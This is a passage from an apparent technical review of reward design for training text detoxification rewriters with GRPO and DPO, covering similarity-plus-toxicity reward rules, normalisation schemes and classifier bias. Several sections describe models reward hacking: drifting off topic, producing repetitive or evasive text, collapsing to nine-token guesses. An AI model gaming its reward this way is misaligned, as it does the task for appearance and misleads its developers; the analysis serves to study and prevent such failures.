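When Ziegenbein and colleagues used an appropriateness classifier as the only reward, GRPO cut the similarity between the rewritten arguments and the originals by more than half. A reward for the rewriting task therefore also has to measure meaning. Researchers usually do this with the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, the same kind of score as SIM. It is quick to compute and needs no human-written rewrite, because it compares the model's rewrite with the source text.

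Yu and colleagues measured similarity with a small Sentence-BERT model in their reward and with a different model, trained on paraphrases, for SIM in their tests. A gain in SIM is therefore unlikely to come only from quirks of the reward's model. But both models reduce each sentence to a single vector, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

### What embedding similarity misses

The best-documented mistake in embedding similarity concerns negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 between two long sentences about research grants that differ only in that one says "may be available" and the other "may very well be available". Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98, although the sentences then contradict each other. This is a single pair, and one "not" changes little of the wording in a long sentence. But *Benchmarking Large Language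 Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports a similar result with another embedding model, in which a correct answer and its negation were among the most similar texts compared.

*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) links the problem to how researchers define similarity, which is mainly by topic. By that standard, two sentences about the colour of a horse are similar even if they contradict each other.

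Changes of stance cause the same difficulty, even without the word "not". *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) studies searches for arguments on one side of a claim. It treats arguments on the other side as the hardest wrong answers to exclude, because both sides use much of the same wording. Detoxification has this problem when a model replaces an insult with a compliment. "Your types of examples are very interesting" shares most of its words with "your types of examples are idiotic", so it would probably score high on both similarity and non-toxicity.

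There seems to be no direct test of how much the score falls when a rewrite drops one of the source's claims. The nearest evidence comes from *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), which argues that comparing the output only with the source works poorly when detoxification requires heavy rewording, because the score can't show whether different words still carry the same content. The paper instead takes a weighted average of the output's similarity to the source and its similarity to a human rewrite. Using this average as a reward would require a human rewrite for every training sentence.

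People who write example rewrites also drop claims. The prompt for Yu and colleagues' untrained baseline has five examples, and one starts from a protest against "unproven conclusions about us". Its rewrite is "Before some racists go on a judging spree, please consider this". This omits that the conclusions are unproven and whom they concern, and it still calls people racists.

The similarity score also errs in the opposite direction by penalising the removal of the insult itself, so human rewrites score well below an unchanged copy on SIM. A similarity reward therefore always favours leaving some of the abuse in place, and the non-toxicity reward has to be strong enough to outweigh this.

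### Four ways to combine the scores

Let N be the classifier's probability that a rewrite is non-toxic and S its similarity to the source. There are four common ways to combine them:

- **Weighted sum:** λN + S, where λ sets the weight of non-toxicity. Yu and colleagues used this rule with λ = 5.
- **Product:** N × S. Rykov and colleagues ranked candidate rewrites this way in the TextDetox competition.
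- **Threshold on the similarity term:** λN + S′, where S′ is zero if S is at or below a minimum τ, and otherwise (S − τ)/(1 − τ).
- **Gate:** λN + S if S is at least τ, and otherwise zero for the whole reward.

Suppose a faithful rewrite has N = 0.80 and S = 0.90, perhaps because it keeps some criticism that the classifier dislikes. An off-topic sentence has N = 0.99 and S = 0.20. Under the weighted sum, the off-topic sentence wins when

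0.99λ + 0.20 > 0.80λ + 0.90, which means λ > 0.70/0.19 ≈ 3.7

In general, the crossover is the difference in similarity divided by the difference in non-toxicity. With GRPO, a small change in λ across the crossover can reverse the advantages. At λ = 3.8, the off-topic sentence's reward is only 0.02 higher, but if the group contains just these two outputs, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of +1 and the other output −1. At λ = 3.6, the signs are reversed.

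The table shows all four rules applied to these two outputs and to two others with invented but plausible scores. One of the added outputs turns the criticism into praise (N = 0.97, S = 0.88), and the other leaves the insult in (N = 0.05, S = 0.97). Here λ is 5 and τ is 0.72.

| Rule | Faithful | Off-topic | Stance reversed | Insult left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 4.90 | 5.15 | 5.73 | 1.22 |
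| Product | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Threshold on similarity | 4.64 | 4.95 | 5.42 | 1.14 |
| Gate | 4.90 | 0 | 5.73 | 1.22 |

The product gives the faithful rewrite a much higher reward than the off-topic sentence, because a low score on either part pulls the whole reward down. It has no λ to tune, since multiplying every reward by a constant doesn't change GRPO's advantages. A developer could give non-toxicity more weight by raising N to a power, but with these scores, the off-topic sentence gets the higher reward again once the power exceeds about 7.

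The threshold offers no protection here, because the off-topic sentence loses only its small similarity score and keeps all its credit for being non-toxic. The crossover falls slightly, to about 3.4, because rescaling also lowers the faithful rewrite's similarity score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used this kind of threshold to train a model with GRPO on translation between Tibetan and Chinese. Without a check on the language, the model often mixed the two, because their multilingual embedding model could score mixed text as close in meaning. They therefore added a reward of 1 for text in a single language and gave similarity a weight of 1.5. The language check is another term in a sum, although they call it a hard constraint. A mixed-language text with perfect similarity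 would therefore get 1.5, more than the 1.45 for a text in the right language with a rescaled similarity of 0.3.

A gate is a real constraint because, with a threshold of 0.72, it rejects the off-topic sentence whatever the value of λ. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) uses a gate to train a speech model to speak in character. If a transcript of the speech differs too much from the intended words, the reward is zero, however good the acting. This is meant to stop the model from learning "expressive gibberish".

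But a gate also causes problems in GRPO. If no rewrite in a group passes, all the rewards are zero and the group provides no training signal for the task. If the only rewrite that passes is one that keeps the insult, its reward of 1.22 is the highest in the group, and training makes the insult more likely. Also requiring a minimum level of non-toxicity would prevent this, but more groups would then have no passing rewrite.

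The gate can also reject good rewrites. When Yu and colleagues filtered 2,186 human rewrites by similarity, 317, about one in seven, scored below 0.6. A gate at 0.72 on the same scores would exclude at least as many. Some of those rewrites lose the point of the source, but others may score low because the source needed more rewording. The right threshold also depends on the embedding model, so developers can't copy a threshold from one system to another.

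None of the four rules corrects the similarity score's errors, and the rewrite with the reversed stance scores higher than the faithful one under all of them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) audits similarity thresholds in AI agent systems. Checking for contradictions, with either a model trained for that purpose or a prompted language model, would address reversed stances more directly than raising the threshold.

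### What happened when the weight changed

Yu and colleagues' λ of 5 is above the crossover of 3.7 in the example, so one might expect their model to have drifted off topic. They trained Llama with four values of λ and found no such collapse:

| Score | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 5 | λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA | 92.85 | 94.34 | 95.98 | 95.23 |
| SIM | 84.54 | 83.99 | 82.39 | 82.62 |
| FL | 85.54 | 85.54 | 88.38 | 85.84 |
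| J | 67.23 | 67.52 | 69.61 | 67.26 |

Between λ = 1 and λ = 5, STA rises by about three points and SIM falls by about two, a mild trade-off. Even at λ = 1, the model removed more toxicity than the version trained by SFT on all the human rewrites, and its similarity was slightly higher. At λ = 7, STA falls slightly and SIM rises slightly. Yu and colleagues suggest that the classifier used in the reward misses some toxicity that the test classifier detects, so giving the reward classifier more weight can't remove that toxicity. The changes between λ = 5 and λ = 7 are also small enough to be noise.

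The SFT stage may be one reason for the stability, because after it the policy rarely writes off-topic text for GRPO to reinforce. Yu and colleagues also trained without SFT, though apparently only at λ = 5, and the rewrites still moved closer to their sources, but not as close as with SFT. The untrained Llama's rewrites were already almost all clean, so the candidates differed mainly in similarity. SFT therefore seems to improve the result, but it does not seem to be the only thing that prevents a collapse.

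Yu and colleagues credit the KL penalty, together with clipping, for keeping the text fluent, but they did not train a model without the penalty or vary its strength.

The range of weights is also narrow. The highest is only seven times the lowest, and no run came close to using the classifier alone. Ziegenbein and colleagues found that similarity can collapse when the reward uses only the classifier, at least for arguments. Nobody seems to have studied the range between λ = 7 and a reward without similarity.

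Another possible explanation is that Yu and colleagues' sweep never reached the crossover for typical sentences. The figure of 3.7 assumes that the faithful rewrite has an N of only 0.80. With the other scores unchanged, the crossover would be 7.8 at an N of 0.90 and 17.5 at 0.95. Their classifier probably learned from human rewrites, so it is likely to give most light edits a score close to 1. If so, the danger is greatest for harsh but polite criticism, which a classifier is more likely to score low, and average scores over a test set could hide the damage.

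### Choosing among rewrites instead of training

*AMEND* applies minimum standards after the model has written its text. The system prompts one small language model, Qwen3.5 4B, to rewrite a sentence in three ways: with minimal edits, in a firm but civil tone, and as a freer paraphrase. The same model then scores each candidate for toxicity, meaning and fluency in separate prompts that don't reveal how the candidate came about. A candidate must score at least 0.72 for meaning and 0.70 for fluency. Among those that pass, the system chooses the one with the highest utility:

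utility = 0.55 × (1 − toxicity) + 0.30 × meaning + 0.15 × fluency

If no candidate passes, the system rejects them all and starts repair from the one that misses the limits by the least.

AMEND only selects among a model's outputs and doesn't change its weights, so its results are not evidence about how a gated reward would behave during GRPO training. AMEND compares only two or three distinct candidates per sentence. GRPO samples many thousands of texts and reinforces whatever scores well, so it has far more chances to find text that passes a gate without keeping the meaning.

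AMEND also measures meaning differently. Its score of 0.72 comes from a language model prompted to check negation, certainty and intent as well as facts. In principle, the model could catch a reversed stance that an embedding misses, but the paper doesn't test this.

In the main experiment, on 100 ParaDetox sentences, choosing among the three rewrites gave a joint score of 0.589, compared with 0.539 for the best single prompt. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.022 to 0.081. The system chose the minimal edit 57% of the time and the free paraphrase only 7%. Allowing up to three rounds of revision added just 0.006, which could be chance. In one example, the toxicity score rose from 0.08 to 0.78 between consecutive rounds. AMEND Lite, a version that needs less computation, allows at most one repair of specific toxic words. It scored 0.660 on another 100 sentences, compared with 0.611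 for the three-round version.

These figures are not comparable with the J scores of Yu and colleagues, because AMEND's joint score replaces the classifier with a list of toxic words and SIM with word overlap with the human rewrite. It scores fluency with simple rules about punctuation and spacing. The test sentences all contained words from a list of harmful terms, so the results provide little evidence about implicit toxicity.

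The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the minimum standards, because they never compare the full rule with the utility formula alone. With these weights, non-toxicity counts 1.8 times as much as meaning, well below the crossover of 3.7, so the formula alone would choose the faithful rewrite over the off-topic one if both were equally fluent. The gain may therefore come mostly from having three different rewrites to choose from. But AMEND Lite makes about 12 model calls per sentence when it runs on its own, while a trained rewriter needs one.

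### Giving each reward the same influence

Choosing λ is hard partly because the two scores vary by different amounts. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara et al., 2025) shows that GRPO's advantages mostly follow whichever reward varies more within a group. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost nothing from the first.

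Their remedy, multi-objective GRPO (MO-GRPO), standardises each reward separately before adding them:

advantage = (N − mean of N)/(standard deviation of N) + (S − mean of S)/(standard deviation of S)

Both means and standard deviations come from the group, so if the rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. Multiplying N by 5 makes no difference, because N's standard deviation also becomes five times as large.

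The earlier groups of rewrites of "so why would anyone believe this moron?" show how this would affect detoxification. The first group contains an insult, which the second replaces with another copy of the faithful rewrite. GRPO uses λ = 5.

| Output | With an insult: GRPO | MO-GRPO | Without: GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so why would anyone trust this moron? | −1.72 | −0.72 | – | – |
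| so why would anyone believe this person? | +0.69 | +1.20 | +0.73 | −0.15 |
| who is this person? | +0.63 | +0.47 | +0.24 | +0.66 |
| The library opens at nine on Saturdays | +0.40 | −0.96 | −1.70 | −0.36 |

In the group with an insult, MO-GRPO favors preserved meaning, as intended. The library sentence's advantage changes from positive to negative, and the faithful rewrite now has clearly the highest advantage. But the library sentence also now has a lower advantage than the insult, which a developer of a moderation tool might not want.

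In the group without an insult, MO-GRPO makes things worse. All four outputs are clean, with N between 0.95 and 0.99, but standardising gives these trivial differences as much weight as the differences in similarity. The rewrite that drops half the message gets the highest advantage, while the faithful rewrites get negative ones. Such groups would become common as training makes most outputs clean.

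Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When they trained Llama 3.2 3B with ordinary GRPO to translate English into Japanese, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to write simple English, which the readability formula scored as very easy Japanese. In translation into Chinese, the share of outputs in another language rose from 14.7% to 68.7% with GRPO but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

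They also changed the reward to heavily penalize text that wasn't Chinese, which cut the share of such text to 1.2% with ordinary GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. The reduction thus came almost entirely from a specific rule against a known failure, and a similarity gate might work the same way in detoxification. MO-GRPO's advantage is that it reduced the failure without anyone having to anticipate it.

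In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from a separate dataset, and kept them fixed. This prevented reward hacking almost as well as standardising within each group. Fixed values might be safer for detoxification, because a difference of 0.03 between two clean rewrites would stay small. However, they found that the statistics vary between datasets, so fixed values can make training unstable. They also warn that some goals, such as safety and style, should not have equal influence, and suggest weighting the rewards after standardising them. A developer would then have to choose a λ again, but the rewards would be on a common scale.

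### When the easier reward wins

Putting rewards on the same scale doesn't solve the problem if one is much easier to earn. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study a main reward, such as one for a correct answer, combined with an auxiliary reward, such as one for a short answer. They prove a theorem about symmetric rules for combining the two. These rules, which include a plain sum, give the same total when the two rewards' values are swapped.

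In their model, each reward is either 0 or 1, and the policy chooses between two useful behaviours and a useless one. One useful behaviour pursues the easy reward and always gets it. The other pursues the main reward and sometimes fails. Both have the same chance, η, of earning the two rewards together. When that doesn't happen, the harder behaviour earns the main reward with probability ρ. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the outcomes are:

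| Behaviour | Both rewards | One reward | Neither | Average, at 0.5 per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue the easy reward | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.550 |
| Pursue the main reward | 10% | 81% | 9% | 0.505 |

The harder behaviour succeeds at the main task 91% of the time but still has the lower average reward, because it gets nothing when it fails. In general, the easy behaviour's average is higher by (1 − η)(1 − ρ) times the value of earning one reward, which is positive unless η or ρ is exactly 1. The theorem states that when this difference is positive, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the easy behaviour towards 100%, wherever the policy starts. This can take a very long time. In one calculation, with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, it took about a million updates.

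Lowering the weight of the easy reward does not reduce its influence when no output in a group earns the main reward. Suppose one output in a group of four earns the easy reward, with a weight of w, and none earns the main one. The rewards are w, 0, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels w, so the first output's advantage is 1.73 whether w is 0.5 or 0.001. Such groups are common on hard prompts.

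Their remedy is trust-anchored gating (TAG), which gives credit for the auxiliary reward only when an output also earns the main one, called the anchor:

reward = anchor × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, an output scores 1 if it earns both rewards, 0.5 if it earns only the anchor, and 0 otherwise. To choose the anchor, Li, Woo and colleagues briefly train a separate copy of the model on each reward and pick the reward that moves the model least, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that an easily exploited reward will pull the model towards text it would almost never have written before. In all their settings, this led them to choose correctness as the anchor.

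They tested the rules on mathematics problems. One auxiliary reward was for answers shorter than 200 tokens, and the other was for a negative final answer, which is correct for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows Qwen3-4B's pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct:

| Reward rule | Short answers: pass@4 | Average tokens | Negative answers: pass@4 | Share negative |
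|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

With the short-answer reward, training on the plain sum led the model to write only a guess of about nine tokens. TAG kept most of the accuracy (0.581, compared with 0.220 for the sum) and still made the answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone. The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked for negative answers with this model but failed with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where pass@4 fell to 0.040.

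The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, because its advantage depends on which reward an output earned as well as on the total, but MO-GRPO still collapsed. This is compatible with its success in translation, where the main problem was that one reward varied more than the other. Standardising the rewards can correct that difference in scale, but it can't make correct answers as easy to produce as short ones. Taking the minimum of the two rewards gives no credit for a short wrong answer, but it collapsed too, probably because a bare guess is sometimes right.

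The same experiments also test the KL penalty, which Yu and colleagues' sweep does not. With the plain sum and the short-answer reward, a penalty of β = 0.01 made practically no difference to Qwen3-4B's accuracy. With β = 1, accuracy stayed close to the untrained model's, so the penalty prevented the collapse only by keeping the model from learning.

The pattern did not hold for Llama 3.1 8B with a short-answer reward, where the plain sum and the minimum kept a single-attempt accuracy of 0.55 to 0.62, not far below TAG's 0.63. All three were well below the 0.77 from training on correctness alone. On programming problems, where the auxiliary reward was for fast code, Qwen3-4B had a pass@4 of 0.350 with the plain sum and 0.595 with TAG.

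All these experiments concern mathematics and code, so applying them to toxicity is an inference. The analogy is natural because writing clean text is much easier than writing clean text that keeps the message. But similarity is also easy to exploit in the rewriting task, since copying the source earns a perfect similarity score. The choice of anchor would therefore decide which failure still gets partial credit. If similarity were the anchor, a copied insult would get 0.5 and a clean but off-topic sentence would get nothing, while anchoring on non-toxicity would reverse those scores.

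Rewriting may also be an easier case than the theorem assumes. In the theorem's model, both behaviours are equally likely to earn the two rewards together. A rewriter that has learned to make light edits earns both far more often than one that changes the subject, so even a plain sum can favour it. This may partly explain why Yu and colleagues saw no collapse. Light edits would not have this advantage on sentences whose message is the insult, because hardly any output can be both clean and faithful. ParaDetox leaves those sentences out, so a weighted sum that works on its test set could still teach a model to change the subject when it is given such sentences elsewhere.

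## What goes wrong when a simple classifier supplies the reward

A toxicity classifier can dominate a reward even when the reward includes similarity. In Yu and colleagues' reward, the classifier's score counts five times as much as similarity. Classifiers need little enough compute to score every rewrite during training, but their errors matter more there than in moderation, where they score text that people happen to write, because training moves the policy towards whatever text scores well. When the measured reward rises while the intended quality falls, researchers call it reward hacking.

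This problem affects GRPO directly because GRPO scores new text in every round. A classifier can harm DPO only before training, when developers use it to choose or create the preference pairs. Nobody seems to have tested how a classifier's labelling errors affect DPO in detoxification, so we have to infer the effects from DPO's loss function. Much of the evidence on reinforcement learning comes from PPO, which can use the same rewards as GRPO.

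### Empty, repetitive or irrelevant text

Because a toxicity classifier scores only the output, a policy can get the full reward by changing the subject. In the continuation task, its outputs can be even less useful.

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, used PPO to train the smallest GPT-2 model with a toxicity classifier's score and a KL penalty. When they removed the penalty, the model's continuations degenerated into repeated fragments. Given "Two Asian girls are talking about", it wrote a few words about success and the government and then repeated "cour" until the text ended. Other continuations ended in strings of "prec" or "Recomm". With the penalty, the model continued the same prompts in mostly readable sentences. The paper prints five examples from each version but gives no fluency scores for the version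 without the penalty, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

A KL penalty doesn't always prevent the problem. Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser (2024), in *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained BlenderBot, a small chatbot, with PPO and a KL penalty for 100 epochs. Results were best after 10 to 20 epochs. After that, the chatbot's replies depended less and less on the user's message, and it often said "I'm not sure what you're talking about" and asked the user to explain. This reply is polite and grammatical, and it is plausible after almost any message, so the usual fluency scores would probably not reveal the problem.

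A reward without a similarity term doesn't always lead to drift. ToxiCleanse RL's rewrites stayed close to their sources, unlike Ziegenbein and colleagues' rewrites of arguments. The systems differed in their starting models, tasks and length of training, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

DPO can't find a string like "cour cour cour" by searching for high scores, because it never scores the policy's new text. It reinforces an irrelevant text only if that text is the preferred half of a pair. This could easily happen if a developer sampled several outputs and used a classifier to choose the preferred one, but people could read the pairs and remove the bad ones before training. Likelihood displacement can also make a DPO-trained model produce irrelevant text, but a classifier's score doesn't guide that process.

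### Scores that are almost equal

Once a policy writes mostly clean text, the classifier's scores cluster near 1, and GRPO magnifies the tiny differences between them. The table compares such a group with one in which the scores differ widely. The last column leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

| Classifier's scores | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|
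| 0.991, 0.993, 0.995, 0.997 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −0.003, −0.001, +0.001, +0.003 |
| 0.05, 0.35, 0.65, 0.95 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −0.45, −0.15, +0.15, +0.45 |

GRPO pushes the policy as hard to prefer an output scored 0.997 over one scored 0.991 as it does to prefer a polite sentence over an insult. Yet the 0.006 gap may exist only because the classifier scores one synonym slightly higher than another.

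Rewards of 0 and 1 don't have this problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that GRPO's update on a prompt is then

update = (standard deviation of the group's rewards) × (average direction that favours the successes − average direction that favours the failures)

The standard deviation is 0.5 if half the outputs succeed, 0.33 if seven out of eight do, and 0 if all of them do. The updates from a prompt therefore shrink as the policy masters it. *PAPO* (2026) observed this when training Qwen2.5 7B with right-or-wrong rewards, where the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. For the four nearly equal scores in the table, the corresponding multiplier is 0.45, almost as high as for a group split evenly between successes and failures. Updates therefore stay large after the toxicity has gone if a classifier's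 raw probabilities are used as rewards.

A developer could round the scores to 0 and 1, much as Villate-Castillo and colleagues did with −1 and +1. Training would then gradually stop changing the model, but every clean text, including the sentence about the library, would get the same reward.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a more direct fix in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which Ziegenbein and colleagues used for their lists of edits, removes both the division by the standard deviation and the division by length. The advantages in the nearly equal group then become 150 times smaller than those in the other group (last column of the table).

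This makes updates from trivial differences small, but it doesn't change which text scores best. In the earlier group of four rewrites that included an insult, the library sentence's advantage rises from +0.40 under GRPO to +0.69 under Dr. GRPO. In the group without an insult, its advantage goes from −1.70 to −0.35, while the insult in the first group gets −2.96 under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO therefore shifts training towards groups that still contain insults and away from groups where the rewrites differ only in how well they preserve meaning. A developer who adopted it might have to give similarity more weight to compensate.

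*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that Dr. GRPO also drops the KL penalty, a third change that could be harmful here. Liu, Chen and colleagues worked on mathematics, where a rule checks the final answer and is equally reliable however far the policy moves. They explain that the penalty is useful when the reward is a trained model, because it keeps the policy near text on which that model is accurate. A toxicity classifier is a trained model, which is a reason to keep the penalty in detoxification.

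The best evidence on text comes from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025). It treats each reward as the text's true quality plus noise. If the outputs in a group differ little in quality, most of the variation in their rewards is noise, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. The paper compares training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without the division, using graded scores from a reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its creative writing score on another test from 61.1 to 68.1. Its answers also became slightly more varied.

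On mathematics problems with rewards of 0 and 1, the same change made little difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found a similar result in a small test on school mathematics, where two runs of Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544, compared with 0.526 for ordinary GRPO. That gap is no larger than the difference between runs. The benefit seems to depend on the type of reward, and the division does harm when the reward is noisy and graded, as a classifier's probability is.

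In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed reward hacking alongside nearly equal scores when they used GRPO to train image generators rather than text models. With one reward model, the scores rose steadily while the pictures became unnaturally dark. They blame an "illusory advantage", in which dividing by the standard deviation of the scores turns negligible gaps between similar images into large advantages. They also argue that smaller advantages would only slow the drift, because the policy would still be learning from the same unreliable differences.

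To fix this, they had a model compare the images two at a time and used each image's share of wins as its reward. This reduced the hacking and improved how well the images matched their prompts. They attribute this partly to the larger spread of the rewards, but that explanation is doubtful because normalization removes the difference in spread. Four outputs in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 again. The improvement more likely comes from comparisons being more reliable than separate scores. In detoxification, a judge that compared two rewrites alongside the source could also consider which one kept the meaning better, but nobody seems to have trained a rewriter this way.

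The damage doesn't always occur. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained recommendation models with a reward based on how many people had named each item. When the rewards in a group varied little, an item that one of 40 people had named could earn the same advantage as an item that all 40 had named. One run diverged after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47, but a run with another model and a control on length trained normally. The paper also tried dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps rewards on a common scale without magnifying the differences within a single group.

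Nearly equal scores can still cause trouble when developers build pairs for DPO, even though DPO doesn't divide by a standard deviation. A pair records only which text is better. If the classifier's scores decide that, a pair with scores of 0.997 and 0.991 has the same weight in the loss at the start of training as a pair with scores of 0.997 and 0.05. Rykov and colleagues paired their best candidate with all the others, which allows such near-ties. Requiring a minimum gap between the scores would exclude them.

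### Toxicity that the classifier misses

Yu and colleagues suggested that a lenient reward classifier caused the slight drop in STA when they gave non-toxicity seven times the weight of similarity. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The drop is only five of the 671 test sentences, and a lenient classifier would better explain STA levelling off than falling. The obvious test is to run the reward classifier on the 32 outputs that failed STA at the higher weight and count how many it accepts, but Yu and colleagues don't report doing this.

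Villate-Castillo and colleagues provide stronger evidence that classifiers miss implicit toxicity. They tested Perspective API and ToxiGen HateBERT, which specialises in implicit toxicity, on three sets of comments. The first two sets were balanced between toxic and non-toxic comments, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| Comments | Accuracy of Perspective API | Accuracy of ToxiGen HateBERT |
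|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, where toxicity is mostly explicit | 91% | 82% |
| ToxiGen, where toxicity is mostly implicit | 62% | 87% |
| Surge AI, unrelated to either classifier | 82% | 80% |

Each classifier does best on data similar to its own training data, which exaggerates the contrast, but 62% is still not far above guessing. Training a policy on Perspective API's score alone does little to discourage hostile text that contains no openly toxic words.

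In the rewriting task, a similarity reward could make this worse, because replacing an open insult with a veiled one keeps more of the source's meaning than removing it. If the classifier misses the veiled insult, that rewrite gets full credit for non-toxicity and a higher similarity score than the harmless rewrite, so GRPO would reinforce it. This is a prediction from the reward formula. Yu and colleagues' models are weak on implicit toxicity, but nobody seems to have measured whether GRPO makes rewriters produce more of it.

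The same errors can put subtly hostile texts among the preferred examples in DPO's data. This data is fixed before training, so people can check a sample to estimate how common such texts are. With GRPO, the first few batches are a poor guide to later errors, because a type of text that is rare at the start can become common once the reward favours it.

Evaluating a model with the same classifier that supplied its reward hides any toxicity that the classifier misses. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained GPT-2 Large to write continuations with a reward of 1 minus Perspective API's toxicity score, then measured the results with Perspective API. The low scores show that the policy learned to write text that Perspective API rates as less toxic, but not whether it also stopped writing the toxicity that Perspective API misses. *RL-IF* and *Dr. Post-Training* avoided this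 by testing with other classifiers, although classifiers trained on similar comments can share the same errors.

Villate-Castillo and colleagues tried to fill the gaps by combining the outputs of Perspective API and ToxiGen HateBERT with logistic regression, a simple statistical model. On the unrelated comments, the combination was 86% accurate, compared with 82% and 80% for the two classifiers alone. If the combination judged a reply non-toxic, a third classifier checked the reply together with the earlier conversation. The context matters because "I agree" is harmless in most conversations but not as an answer to a call for violence.

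They then looked for forum comments that provoked toxic replies from the chatbot. The combined system classified the replies to 14.1% of 1.5 million comments as toxic. Perspective API accounted for 4.5 percentage points, ToxiGen HateBERT for 5.0 and the context classifier for 4.6. Unless the last two produced many false positives, Perspective API alone would have missed about two-thirds of the toxic replies.

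PPO with this combined reward lowered the share of toxic replies on a test set from 24% to 5%. The researchers did not run PPO with a single classifier for comparison, and they describe no independent classifier for the final test, so the benefit of combining classifiers is uncertain. The context classifier was correct about 87% of the time but still had trouble with replies that agreed with a toxic statement, one of the cases it was meant to detect.

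The combination also produces more false alarms than the first stage alone, because the third classifier can reject a reply but can't overturn a rejection by the first two. False alarms about toxicity are not random, so they may do more harm than random errors would. Villate-Castillo and colleagues expect false positives to do little harm unless they greatly outnumber correct verdicts, but that may be true only if the errors are random.

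### Harmless speech that the classifier scores as toxic

Some classifiers give higher toxicity scores to harmless text that mentions a minority or uses a minority's dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence. In a 2018 study, identity terms had become false signals of toxicity because they appeared so often in abusive training examples. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a bias against African American English in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

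Part of the error comes from the annotators who label the data. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. In a later study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Adding more labels of the same kind would therefore not correct the classifier.

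The problem persists in toxic-bert, a popular open classifier. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for text in African American English as for text in standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. Differences in what the texts say can also affect these averages, so the ratios don't measure dialect bias exactly.

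Training on these false alarms can teach a model to avoid the harmless text that was flagged. Two papers warned of this in 2021, before DPO and GRPO existed. According to Faal and colleagues' summary, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al.) found that detoxified models became less useful for the language of marginalised groups. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al.) found that detoxification reduced a model's coverage of those groups and their dialects. Stronger detoxification made the bias worse.

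With this reward formula, GRPO could do the same to rewriting. Suppose the writer of a toxic complaint mentions being gay, and the policy produces two polite rewrites, which we give invented scores. The first keeps this fact and scores 0.90 for non-toxicity and 0.90 for similarity. The second leaves it out and scores 0.98 and 0.85. With Yu and colleagues' weights, the first earns a reward of 5.40 and the second 5.75, so the policy gets a higher reward for omitting the writer's identity. The second would still earn more if the two scores had equal weight, with 1.83 against 1.80. Nobody seems to have measured how GRPO-trained rewriters treat identity or dialect.

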